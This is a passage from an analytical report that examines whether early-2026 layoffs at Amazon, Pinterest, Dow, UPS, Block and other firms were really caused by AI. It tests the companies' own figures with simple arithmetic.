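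Journalists again addressed AI's role where Amazon had left the cause unstated, with one report suggesting a link and another saying the company had denied one. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) quoted Jassy's 2025 memo near the end, then noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cuts. Baller Alert, an entertainment site, published Grace L.'s *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026), but the statement it quotes from Glasser does not mention AI. Almost eighteen months after the memo, Amazon could hardly cut jobs without reporters asking about AI, whether or not the company brought it up.

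By Amazon's own account, its January layoffs were none of the three kinds of AI cut. Amazon said in the June memo that it might make replacement or anticipatory cuts in the future, but it never linked a particular layoff to that forecast.

### What Pinterest told investors

Pinterest was more direct about AI. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 27 January 2026, it said it would cut "less than 15%" of its staff and reduce its office space. It said it was moving resources to "AI-focused roles" and AI products, and changing how it sold its services. It expected the restructuring to cost $35 million to $45 million before tax and to be complete by 30 September.

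Pinterest did not give the number of jobs. The usual figure of about 780 comes from the 5,205 full-time employees it had in September 2025:

0.15 × 5,205 ≈ 781

Since the company said "less than 15%", this is an upper limit. It also depends on the starting headcount. CBS News, in *Pinterest fired 2 engineers who built an internal layoff tracker*, put the workforce at about 4,700 before the layoffs, which would give a limit of about 705.

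Pinterest said it was acting to "reallocate" resources, which suggests that it cut jobs to fund AI. It did not tell investors that AI was doing the work of the people it dismissed.

PPC Land nevertheless wrote that the restructuring mainly affected roles that AI automation had made redundant. The same article noted that Pinterest had not broken down the lost jobs by function or location. Without that information, outsiders could not tell which roles had been cut or whether automation had made them unnecessary.

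AI could still have replaced some of the jobs, particularly in sales. In October 2024, Pinterest introduced Performance+, which uses AI to choose the audience for an advertisement and divide up the budget. PPC Land reported that advertisers had to enter half as much information as before. Advertisers who can set up a campaign alone may not need to call a sales representative, so Pinterest might need fewer representatives, and this could be part of the reason for the planned change in sales. But the measured reduction was in the advertisers' work, and Pinterest did not claim that Performance+ had reduced the work of its own staff.

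Chief executive Bill Ready's message to employees was closer to the filing. A laid-off designer wrote on LinkedIn that Ready was "doubling down on an AI-forward approach", according to LeadDev's *Pinterest fires two engineers for building layoff-tracking tool* (2026). LeadDev also reported an AI-focused hiring push, as one would expect if Pinterest really was moving positions to AI.

### Growth, rivals and the purpose of the cuts

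Pinterest was growing when it announced the layoffs. In the third quarter of 2025 it had 600 million monthly users, and its revenue was 17% higher than a year earlier. But much larger companies dominated its market. PPC Land estimated that Amazon, Google and Meta took about 72% of US spending on digital advertising in 2025. TikTok was also competing with Pinterest for young shoppers.

Analysts disagreed about the purpose of Pinterest's cuts. Jeremy Goldman of the research firm Emarketer thought they looked "more defensive than strategic", because Pinterest had shown neither clear savings nor a concrete way for AI to increase revenue. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell saw them as part of a wider pattern of companies showing investors that they are cutting elsewhere to fund their AI spending.

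Both explanations could be right. A company losing ground to rivals with better AI might well cut other jobs to fund its own AI work. Pinterest would then have been honest about where the money was going, and competition would explain why Pinterest had to move it. Whether this amounts to AI-washing depends on what Pinterest would have done without an AI plan. Its explanation was fair if it would have kept the people it dismissed, but exaggerated AI's part if it would have dismissed them anyway to protect its profits.

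### The engineers who listed the dismissed staff

Pinterest's chief security officer told engineers at a meeting that the company would not release a list of the people it had laid off, citing their privacy. After the meeting, two engineers wrote scripts that collected the names and locations of everyone who had been laid off, and shared the results. Pinterest fired both engineers, and a spokesperson told CBS News that they had improperly accessed confidential information and violated their former colleagues' privacy.

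Ready called such behavior "obstructionist". He told a company meeting that Pinterest was at a "critical moment" and that employees who disagreed with its direction should consider working elsewhere, according to *Pinterest Employees Built a Tool to Track Layoffs. The CEO Fired Them* (Small, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez saw the firings as a sign that power in American companies had shifted back from employees to employers.

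Pinterest's privacy argument is reasonable for withholding names, but the company could have published the number of jobs lost in each department without identifying anyone. Its staff and the public could then have seen whether the cuts fell on work that AI could plausibly do.

### Pinterest's results after the cuts

Pinterest's accounts for 2026 offer an indirect check on whether it was moving money or just saving it. In the second quarter its revenue rose 18.2% to $1.18 billion, but its operating margin fell from −0.4% to −4.7%, according to StockStory's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) Beats Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations But Stock Drops* (2026). The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, so a negative one means that costs exceeded revenue. The costs can be worked out from these figures:

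- Second quarter of 2025: revenue of about $998 million × 1.004 ≈ $1,002 million
- Second quarter of 2026: revenue of $1,180 million × 1.047 ≈ $1,235 million

Pinterest's costs therefore rose by about 23%, faster than its revenue, in the months after it announced that it would dismiss up to 15% of its staff. Restructuring charges account for part of the increase, but even if all $45 million had fallen in that quarter, other costs would still have grown by about 19%.

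This fits a company that was spending its savings on something else, as the filing had led investors to expect, better than one that was simply shrinking to save money. It does not prove that the money went to AI, because Pinterest had also planned to complete its purchase of tvScientific, a television advertising company, in the first half of the year. Ready called AI "a clear accelerant" for the business, MediaPost reported in *Pinterest Focuses On AI Investments In Q2 Earnings Report* (2026).

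Pinterest's third quarter, which ended on the day the restructuring was due to finish, went less well. Revenue growth slowed to 12%, and European revenue was flat at $193 million, according to Engage's *Pinterest cresce del 12% nel Q3 2026* (2026). Net income fell to $21.5 million, dpa-AFX reported in *Pinterest Inc. Reveals Drop In Q3 Bottom Line* (2026). The user base kept growing, by more than 20 million in three months, but 17 million of the new users were outside the company's core markets, according to Hutchinson's *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3* (2026).

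Pinterest could have moved money to AI, as it said in January, and still had disappointing sales. A better test would compare the number of jobs it cut with the number of AI jobs it had filled by 30 September. If it cut 700 jobs and hired 400 people to work on AI, it did much of what it told investors it would do. If it hired only 20, either most of the money went to things like computing power or AI was a small part of the plan. Pinterest's statements support the view that it cut jobs to fund AI, and its rising costs are consistent with that, but revenue and profit don't show how many of the lost jobs were replaced by AI jobs.

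## What Dow and UPS said about their cuts

Dow and UPS announced job cuts in the same week as Amazon and Pinterest. Dow named AI as one of several ways to raise its earnings. UPS was cutting jobs because it had decided to deliver fewer parcels for Amazon, and other people, not UPS, connected those cuts with AI.

### Dow's plan to add $2 billion in earnings

On 29 January 2026, Dow announced a plan called Transform to Outperform, which would eliminate about 4,500 of its roughly 34,600 jobs, or 13%. The aim was to add at least $2 billion to operating earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Dow expected about two thirds of this to come from higher productivity and one third from growth, and it set targets for each year:

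| Year | Added operating earnings | Cash cost of the plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026 | $500 million | $800–1,000 million |
| 2027 | a further $1,200 million | $300–500 million |
| 2028 | a further $300 million | none |
| Total | $2,000 million | $1,100–1,500 million |

The costs include $600 million to $800 million in severance, which comes to between $133,000 and $178,000 for each job.

Dow mentioned AI once in the announcement, as part of how it would reach its earnings target. It mentioned the 4,500 jobs separately, in a list of one-time costs. Dow did not say that AI would do those people's work, or how many of the jobs AI made unnecessary.

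Much of the $2 billion probably has to come from something other than salaries. If each job cost Dow $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, eliminating 4,500 jobs would save $675 million a year, about half of the expected productivity gain. Karen Carter, then chief operating officer, told investors that Dow would also look for savings in raw materials and logistics, Manufacturing Dive reported. Dow also planned to use fewer outside workers, according to Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026).

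### Dow's losses and earlier cuts

Dow was losing money when it announced the plan. In results published the same day, Dow (2026) reported that its sales had fallen from $43.0 billion in 2024 to $40.0 billion in 2025. Operating earnings after depreciation fell from $2.6 billion to $0.4 billion. The company made a net loss of $2.4 billion, much of it from $1.9 billion in restructuring charges and write-downs. In the last quarter, its prices were 8% lower than a year earlier and its sales volume was 2% lower. Chief executive Jim Fitterling called this an "unprecedented industry downturn".

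Dow did not expect a quick recovery either. It forecast sales of $9.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026, while analysts had expected $10.33 billion. Reuters described an industry with stagnant demand, too much capacity worldwide and rising costs in Europe. Any of these could lead a chemicals maker to cut jobs even without AI.

Dow had also cut jobs twice in the previous three years. It announced about 2,000 job cuts in January 2023, and a $1 billion savings plan in 2025 led to about 1,500 layoffs. The 2026 plan, at 4,500 jobs, was three times the size of the 2025 round. AI may explain some of that increase, but so could the fall in operating earnings, which had dropped by more than four fifths in the meantime. Dow would probably have cut many jobs in 2026 without AI, although perhaps not as many as it did.

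### What AI was supposed to do at Dow

Dow's executives described only in general terms which tasks AI would take over. Carter said Dow would use automation and AI throughout its "end-to-end" processes, meaning whole chains of work such as taking an order, scheduling production, shipping the goods and sending the invoice. According to the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog's summary of an answer on the earnings call (*陶氏化學 (DOW) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*), AI would help automate work, simplify processes and analyze data, and several departments had already seen early results.

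If the summary is accurate, Dow was further along than the clients Forrester described, most of whom had not started on an AI system. But the summary doesn't name the departments, and Dow had not said which units or sites would lose jobs, so outsiders could not check whether the cuts fell where Dow was using AI.

On the call, Fitterling said that "geopolitical dynamics, rapid advances in AI and automation and economic volatility" required new approaches. In the results published that day, he described the same plan without naming AI, referring instead to "adopting the best available technologies".

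Dow's cuts probably made up most of January's count of AI-attributed job cuts. If the company had announced the same plan but written "technology" instead of "AI and automation", the count might have been less than half as large.

Managers seem to have cut some jobs before AI could do the work. Dow expected around 70% of the costs in 2026 but only a quarter of the added earnings, which fits that explanation. However, almost any restructuring has this pattern, because a company pays severance when people leave and saves their salaries afterwards.

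### Dow's recovery

Dow's finances improved sooner than it had forecast. Dow (2026) reported in April that margins had begun to rise in March, after the conflict in the Middle East restricted global supply. In July, Dow (2026) reported that second-quarter sales were 20% higher than a year earlier and that it had made a net profit of $802 million. Almost all of the sales growth came from higher prices, while sales volume fell by 1%. Third-quarter sales rose 13% to $11.3 billion, according to Dow (2026).

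Dow went ahead with the plan anyway. Carter, by then chief executive, said in July that it would bring in about $200 million more in 2026 than expected, for a total of roughly $700 million. *New Dow CEO drives 'transformation' back to profitability amid oil market upheaval* (Blum, 2026) also described continued cost cutting and restructuring under Carter.

This is some, but not strong, evidence that Dow had reasons for the cuts beyond the downturn. A company that cut jobs only to survive a bad market might have kept more people once prices recovered. But Dow was not selling more chemicals, and prices that rose because of a war can fall again.

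The July results also don't show that AI produced the savings. Carter credited "self-help initiatives", Dow's term for its own cost and growth measures, and did not mention AI. Spending on sales and administration, which one might expect office automation to reduce, rose from $347 million to $535 million in a year. Some of that increase may have been a temporary cost of the plan. A list from Dow of the processes it has automated, with the number of people who worked on each before and after, would be a better test.

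### UPS and the parcels it no longer wanted

On 27 January, two days before Dow's announcement, UPS said it would cut up to 30,000 operational jobs during the year. Operational jobs include drivers and package handlers, according to Bloomberg's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026). CBS News' *UPS to slash workforce by up to 30,000 jobs this year* reported that UPS had about 490,000 employees worldwide, so the cut was up to about 6% of its staff.

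The reason was an agreement UPS had reached in early 2025 to reduce its Amazon deliveries by more than half by June 2026. UPS wanted this because, although Amazon was its largest customer, about 60% of the work for Amazon lost money, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*. Parcels from Amazon's own warehouses were unprofitable, unlike customers' returns and parcels from independent shops that sell through Amazon.

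UPS called this withdrawal the "glide-down". For 2026 it planned to:

- carry 1 million fewer Amazon parcels a day
- use about 25 million fewer hours of labor
- close 24 buildings in the first half of the year, and possibly more later
- save $3 billion.

UPS's explanation is easier to check than Dow's. UPS had set its target for Amazon deliveries well before the layoffs of early 2026, and in the last quarter of 2025 it carried 10.6% fewer domestic parcels a day than a year earlier. With fewer parcels, a delivery company needs fewer people to sort and deliver them, whatever technology it uses.

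The withdrawal may not explain all the cuts. UPS had expected to cut 20,000 operational jobs in 2025 but cut 34,000, so either the first estimate was too low or something else contributed. UPS was also carrying fewer low-priced parcels from Chinese online shops and had installed automated sorting in 57 buildings that year.

Many of the 30,000 jobs would disappear without layoffs. Finance chief Brian Dykes said UPS would reach the figure through attrition and a second round of voluntary buyouts for full-time drivers. An estimated 2,000 drivers had accepted the first offer, which the Teamsters union opposed as too low. If a similar number accepted the second, attrition would have to account for most of the reduction.

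### What 25 million hours amounts to

Dykes gave both the number of jobs and the number of hours, which makes it possible to work out how much labor each job represented:

25,000,000 hours ÷ 30,000 jobs ≈ 833 hours per job

A full-time job of 40 hours a week comes to 2,080 hours a year. The average lost job accounted for only 40% of that, or 16 hours a week, which suggests that many of the jobs were part-time. Some may also have been full-time jobs that ended partway through the year. Ending one on 1 August, for example, saves about 870 hours by the end of December.

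Twenty-five million hours is about what 12,000 full-time employees work in a year. The figure of 30,000 therefore makes the UPS cuts look larger than they were, especially next to the 16,000 corporate jobs Amazon cut.

The hours can also be compared with the lost parcels. One million fewer parcels a day, over about 250 delivery days, is 250 million parcels a year:

25,000,000 hours ÷ 250,000,000 parcels = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes per parcel

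Six minutes is a believable time to sort, load and deliver a parcel, judging by UPS's plans for the 2026 holiday season. The company wanted 100,000 seasonal workers to help with an additional 4 million parcels a day, according to *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* (Estrada, 2026). That is 40 parcels per seasonal worker, which would take four hours at six minutes each, about the length of a part-time shift. This estimate is rough, because permanent staff handle some of the additional parcels and UPS gave up the Amazon work gradually. Still, it suggests that the loss of parcels could account for nearly all of the hours without any new machines.

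### Sorting machines and generative AI

UPS said automation was part of its plan. CBS News listed closing buildings and efforts to "deploy automation" among UPS's other ways of reducing costs. Dykes said UPS was closing older, labor-intensive sites and moving their parcels to automated ones.

Automation means using machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do, and much of it involves no AI. In an automated parcel depot, a conveyor carries each parcel past a scanner that reads the label, and a mechanical arm pushes the parcel onto the belt for the right truck. The machine can follow a fixed rule, such as sending every parcel for one postcode to the same belt. UPS has also put radio readers in its US delivery vehicles to detect tagged parcels, so workers don't have to scan each label by hand.

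Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents, produces text, images or computer code using patterns learned from very large numbers of examples. It could tell a customer where a parcel is or draft a contract for a new client, but it cannot deliver the parcel. Most of the 2026 debate about AI layoffs concerned this technology's effect on office work.

The boundary between AI and other automation is not always clear. A sorting machine may use AI to read a crumpled label, and AI can help plan a driver's route. But a conveyor would reduce the number of handlers a depot needs even if the depot used ordinary barcode scanners.

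The increase in automation also seems too small to explain most of the 2026 cuts. UPS expected to process 68% of its parcels in automated buildings by the end of the year, up from 66.5% at the end of 2025. It carries roughly 16 million US parcels a day outside the holiday season, judging by its forecast that the additional 4 million would raise the total by about 25%. An increase of 1.5 percentage points is therefore about 240,000 parcels a day, and people still have to load and deliver them. By contrast, UPS would do no work on the million Amazon parcels it was giving up. Machines installed in 2025 could have saved more labor in 2026, but UPS did not say how many jobs they replaced.

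Generative AI is more relevant to UPS's office jobs. The company also cut 14,000 management jobs in 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *UPS outlines 30,000 job cuts as Amazon partnership winds down*. AI might have taken over some of that work, but those cuts were separate from the 30,000 operational job cuts that put UPS in the news in January 2026.

The same distinction applies to Dow, which referred to "AI and automation" together. At a chemicals maker, the phrase could mean a chatbot that drafts purchase orders or a control system that adjusts valves without an operator. Dow did not say how much of its plan depended on either.

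### How UPS became linked to AI

HR Grapevine's article shows how the UPS cuts could come to be linked to AI. It attributed most of the changes to Amazon, but the label above the headline was "Automation attrition". Automation was one of UPS's methods and attrition was how people would leave, but the main reason for the cuts was the loss of Amazon parcels.

Many people treat "automation" and "AI" as interchangeable. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, tracks layoffs for which companies or news reports directly named "AI or automation" as a driver. That rule could include layoffs attributed to automation that doesn't use AI, such as a new conveyor belt. On 2 October 2026, the list's total for the year was more than 170,000 employees, while the Challenger tally, which records automation separately, had about 120,000 AI-attributed cuts through September. The broader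 rule tends to raise the total, though the difference may have other causes, such as layoffs outside the United States. Challenger evidently counted the UPS cuts as contract loss.

The cuts came in the same week, and the Associated Press covered them in one story under a headline about Dow and AI. Readers could easily have concluded that the companies were cutting jobs for the same reason. UPS's plan also featured Amazon prominently, but as a customer, not as a company that expected AI to shrink its workforce.

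UPS did not blame AI for its cuts, so accusing it of AI-washing makes little sense. The case against Dow is stronger, but Dow said AI was only part of its plan and was open about the downturn. Dow was vague about what AI would do, which is a different fault from inventing a role for it.

### UPS since January

UPS finished reducing its Amazon deliveries at the end of June, as planned. It had given up about 2 million parcels a day and saved about $4.5 billion over 18 months, Estrada reported in *UPS CFO on the lessons learned from scaling back Amazon* (2026). In October, UPS was still closing buildings and cutting jobs, and said it was on track to save $3 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026).

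UPS delivered fewer parcels in the third quarter, but its revenue rose 6.7% to nearly $22.9 billion because it charged more for each one, according to *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* (Yamanouchi, 2026). Net income fell 11.3%, which Yamanouchi attributed to the company's supply chain business. Deliveries for the customers UPS wanted to keep had begun to grow again, by 3.7% for small and medium-sized American businesses. This is what one would expect if UPS was cutting jobs to get rid of unprofitable work.

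It is harder to tell whether UPS cut all 30,000 jobs. Yamanouchi put UPS's workforce at about 460,000 in October, 30,000 fewer than CBS News reported in January. But news reports often repeat the headcount from a company's last annual report, so the January figure may date from before the 48,000 job cuts of 2025. In that case, the difference is weak evidence of how many jobs UPS cut in 2026.

Chief executive Carol Tomé said UPS was entering the holiday season with the "most automated and efficient network in our history". The company still planned to hire at least 40,000 of its 100,000 seasonal workers in a single weekend in November. AI was also bringing UPS some business. Dykes told Estrada that the company was pursuing about 100 potential customers in data center construction, which requires deliveries of computers, racks and cooling equipment.

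## Companies that said AI let them work with fewer people

Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, went much further than Dow. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said AI tools already let a smaller staff do more. Critics accused Block of AI-washing too, but the accusation is harder to support in Block's case because it had working tools and published figures on what they did.

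### Dorsey's letter

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that "a significantly smaller team" using the company's tools "can do more and do it better". He said that Block was already seeing this internally and that the tools were improving faster every week. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year.

If Dorsey's smaller team could already do more, AI had presumably taken over some work, but he was also counting on the tools to improve. He didn't say how many of the 4,000 job cuts were due to work AI had already taken over and how many depended on future improvements, or which occupations would lose the most people.

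Block's gross profit, the revenue left after direct costs, rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, so falling sales can't explain the cuts. But a healthy company can still want higher profits. In the same letter, Block forecast that gross profit would grow 18% in 2026 and adjusted operating income, its preferred measure of profit, would grow 54%. Operating income can only grow that much faster than gross profit if costs rise slowly, and dismissing 40% of the staff is one way to hold them down.

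### Had Block hired too many people?

Block had 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to the news site Parameter. Dorsey admitted at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". Block then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) also described a restructuring under way since 2024, while the share price lagged.

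Overhiring explains those earlier rounds well but the last one less well, because by the end of 2025 Block had fewer people than in 2023 and its gross profit was growing faster each quarter. But a growing company can still be overstaffed. If Block had 2,000 more people than it needed in February, AI could account for at most half of the cuts, and Dorsey's explanation would be exaggerated but not false.

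On 7 February, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a much smaller cut. Nineteen days later, the figure was 40% of staff. Dorsey told Wired that sharp recent advances in AI tools had prompted the cuts. But the tools can't have improved enough in under three weeks to make four times as many people unnecessary, so either he had already been planning the larger cut or he changed his mind about how much to rely on the tools.

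Fortune (2026) reported that Block dismissed a woman it had hired only weeks earlier to build AI. Block probably would not have hired her if it had worked out well in advance which jobs AI would make unnecessary. But this is one case in 4,000, and the recruiter may not have known what Dorsey was planning.

### What Block's tools were doing

Block began developing a tool called Goose in early 2024. It connects AI models to a company's systems so that they can carry out tasks there as well as answer questions. A later tool, Builderbot, works on the company's own software. In a shareholder letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May, Block gave these figures:

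- Builderbot was making 15% of changes to production code, the code that customers actually use, with people only deciding whether to release them.
- Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April.
- Each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many production code changes in mid-April as in January.

The layoffs themselves could have raised the last figure. If 100 engineers make 100 changes a week and the company dismisses 40 who made none, the average rises from 1 to 1.67 although nobody is working faster. But Block reported an increase to 2.5, and 60 engineers making 2.5 changes each produce 150. So if Block cut its engineers by about the same proportion as its whole staff, the remaining engineers were together making about 50% more changes than the full team had before.

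That is a large increase, but the number of code changes is a poor measure of useful work. An engineer with an AI tool may split one job into five small changes, or fix things that nobody would have bothered with before. Block also reported that the rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, which suggests that the extra code was not written carelessly. But this rate would also fall if engineers divided the same work into more changes, and Block partly credited a wider effort to improve reliability.

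Several former employees disputed Dorsey's account in The Guardian, according to LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026). One distinguished between "what's technically possible" and a chief executive's interpretation of how AI works. People who have just lost their jobs have reason to be bitter, but they also know what the work involved.

Both sides could be right about different jobs. Block's figures are mostly about engineering, while the cuts covered the whole company. For the rest of the staff, Block said that everyone was using AI tools, which doesn't show that the tools could do anyone's job. In the same quarter, Block also expanded its field sales team, which visits shops and restaurants to sell them Square, in the United States and abroad. This fits Dorsey's argument, since a company that was simply short of money would have had less reason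 to hire.

Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer, told LeadDev that a company citing AI in layoffs should be able to point to concrete changes that AI produced. Block can do this for its software work, where it has published more evidence than any other company in this report that announced cuts in early 2026. It has offered much less evidence for customer service, finance and legal work.

### Block after the cuts

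Dorsey has continued to defend the decision, saying in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy the strategy, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). By then he had a growing commercial interest in saying so. Block has since launched Builderlab, a platform that sells its internal AI tools to other companies. Block's chief operating officer expected AI tools to start bringing in revenue directly in the fourth quarter, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026).

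In the third quarter of 2026, the company's gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion, while its spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese business report, concluded that AI and automation were making up for the smaller staff.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) gave a different explanation. It credited the 92% rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, which lent 40% more than a year earlier. This seems to leave out the layoffs. Block expected them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, which can be compared with the increase in profit:

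- Expected savings per quarter: $800–900 million ÷ 4 = $200–225 million
- Increase in adjusted operating income: $923 million − $480 million = $443 million

If the savings arrived evenly, they account for about half of the increase. Lending probably explains much of the rest.

Neither explanation shows who or what is doing the work of the people who left. A company saves their wages whether AI does their work, their colleagues work longer hours to do it, or nobody does it. The fall in product development spending is more informative, because Block has kept releasing products, including a self-service kiosk for restaurants and an AI voice model. But that spending fell by only 11%, while Block had cut its staff by 40%. Block may have dismissed fewer people from product development than from other areas, or used some of the savings to pay for computing.

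Problems caused by the layoffs could also take longer to appear. Block's losses on loans and transactions rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, faster than its lending grew. This could equally reflect riskier borrowers or fewer people checking them. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said repayment was strong.

On 4 November, the day after publishing these results, Block told more employees they were losing their jobs. Dorsey had argued in February for a single large cut, because repeated rounds were "destructive to morale". The new cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, and Block did not disclose how many people were leaving. According to Baller Alert, which drew on Business Insider's reporting, Block wrote to staff about "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI.

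These cuts look at least as much like replacement by AI as those in February. Other companies already give AI work like answering customer questions and doing routine risk checks, and Block had eight more months of experience with its tools. If AI did replace these workers without Block saying so, that is the opposite of AI-washing, and a count of companies' stated reasons would leave these cuts out.

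Dorsey now also emphasizes management. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), published on 5 December, reported that he attributed the 4,000 dismissals to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, an explanation similar to Andy Jassy's comments about layers at Amazon. Dorsey's February post on X had already paired AI tools with "smaller and flatter teams" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But if too many managers were the main problem, Block could have removed them without AI.

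The two reasons may be connected. If managers spend their days collecting progress reports and passing them upward, software that reads the company's records could do part of that job, which would make the loss of managers partly a replacement cut. Ahuja has suggested that AI agents could even appear on organization charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). However, Block has published no figures on managers' work comparable to those on code.

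### Why software work is the likeliest place for replacement

Computers can check software more easily than most other office work. An AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error message, fix the mistake and try again without asking anyone. It can't check a sales pitch this way, because only the customer knows whether it worked. Programmers also keep most of their work in digital records that AI can read. Block saw such records as an advantage for the whole company, because its employees work remotely and record their decisions and designs.

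METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their coding ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model with a "time horizon" of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on hard tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, on mostly software tasks.

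If a model completes a three-day task half the time, somebody has to catch the failures. Working code may also be badly written, so the coding company Cognition grades AI-written changes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) by whether the people in charge of a project would accept them. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

People are still commonly involved in writing code, even at AI companies. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The other 12% or so needed no such help, which is close to the 15% Block reported for early April, though the two companies may count differently. Both figures suggest that AI lets fewer engineers produce the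 same software, but neither suggests that a company can do without engineers.

Faster coding can also create work for other staff. Vinny Costa, a software engineer at a large gaming company until the end of 2025, told LeadDev that AI tools had made more work for product managers, analysts and middle managers, who had more decisions and meetings. If that is typical, a company that dismisses managers because its engineers have become faster may be cutting the wrong jobs.

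Michael O'Grady, who wrote the Forrester forecast with J. P. Gownder, doubts that technology jobs are especially vulnerable. He told LeadDev that computer and mathematical occupations were "quite a small share" of the jobs AI was likely to eliminate, and that cost-cutting might therefore explain many of the cuts attributed to AI. But these occupations are also a fairly small share of all jobs. Technology companies also employ many salespeople, administrators and finance staff, and O'Grady found that such jobs were at higher risk. His results therefore don't show that AI was a poor explanation for a technology company's layoffs.

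The date of the forecast matters too. Forrester published it in January 2026, and METR found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the ten months from January to November contain about 2.8 doublings:

2^(10 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 7

The best models in November could therefore handle coding tasks about seven times as long as the best models in January could. Even if a critic was right in January that a company's AI could not do its programmers' work, the same criticism may be wrong about that company's layoffs in November.

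A company that dismissed its programmers in January and got an AI system that could do their work in October still made an anticipatory cut, though one that turned out well, rather than a replacement cut. Companies also need time to put better models to use. Gownder's estimate of 18 to 24 months to build a working system, if still accurate, would mean that many companies cutting jobs in November were using systems they had begun planning in 2024 or 2025. Companies whose employees can just start using a new coding agent have much less to build, which is another reason to expect replacement in software first.

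### HP and Atlassian

HP, which makes computers and printers, announced in November 2025 that it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by the end of its 2028 financial year. The cuts would affect product development, internal operations and customer support. HP planned to use AI to develop products faster, serve customers better and raise productivity, and expected to save about $1 billion a year by the end of the plan.

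Unlike Dow, HP named the areas of work, and AI could plausibly replace people in two of them. But its upper estimate was 50% higher than its lower one, so managers evidently did not yet know how many people they could do without. When HP announced the cuts, most were based on what it expected AI to do. HP also faced higher prices for memory chips, which would have given it a reason to save money even without AI.

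Atlassian, the Australian software company that cut 1,600 jobs in March 2026, is often mentioned together with Block, and LeadDev discussed both in one article as possible examples of AI-washing. But the two companies gave different reasons. Atlassian said it was cutting jobs mainly to fund AI. To refute that, one would have to show that the money went elsewhere, not just that AI hadn't taken over the work. Atlassian's engineers may also have become more productive, but its stated reason doesn't depend on that.

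### Procter & Gamble and the insurers

Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce, which includes manufacturing and logistics, by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld.

The plan probably made up a large part of the 20,992 cuts that employers attributed to AI in November. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts of all kinds and insurers 5,711, so at least 8,332 of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Makers of consumer products, some of which cited AI, announced 16,807 cuts. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of Ohio's cuts were Procter & Gamble's and the firm attributed them to AI, a single plan lasting until 2030 caused most of November's increase in AI-attributed cuts.

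Procter & Gamble could carry out much of the plan without dismissing anyone. If 6% of the workers left each year and the company replaced none of them, the workforce would be 22% smaller after four years. By then managers would know whether the technology works, and could hire again if it doesn't.

The rapid progress in coding is less relevant here because making and shipping detergent is physical work. Doing it with fewer people requires packing machines, robots and vehicles as well as software. As at UPS, many of those machines may not depend on AI. Better software could reduce the work of planning production or ordering materials, but the people who do that work are unlikely to make up a quarter of such a workforce.

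AI is a more natural fit for insurance, because much of the work is reading documents and applying rules to them. Insurers' 5,711 job cuts in November were the most that Challenger, Gray & Christmas had ever recorded for the industry in one month, slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. But only some of the insurers cited AI, and a claims department can also shrink because the company has sold fewer policies.

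### Qantas and work moved abroad

On 10 November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts. *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that the airline would move some corporate functions abroad as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected workers, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Unions more generally argued that lower-paid workers abroad, not AI, were replacing Australians.

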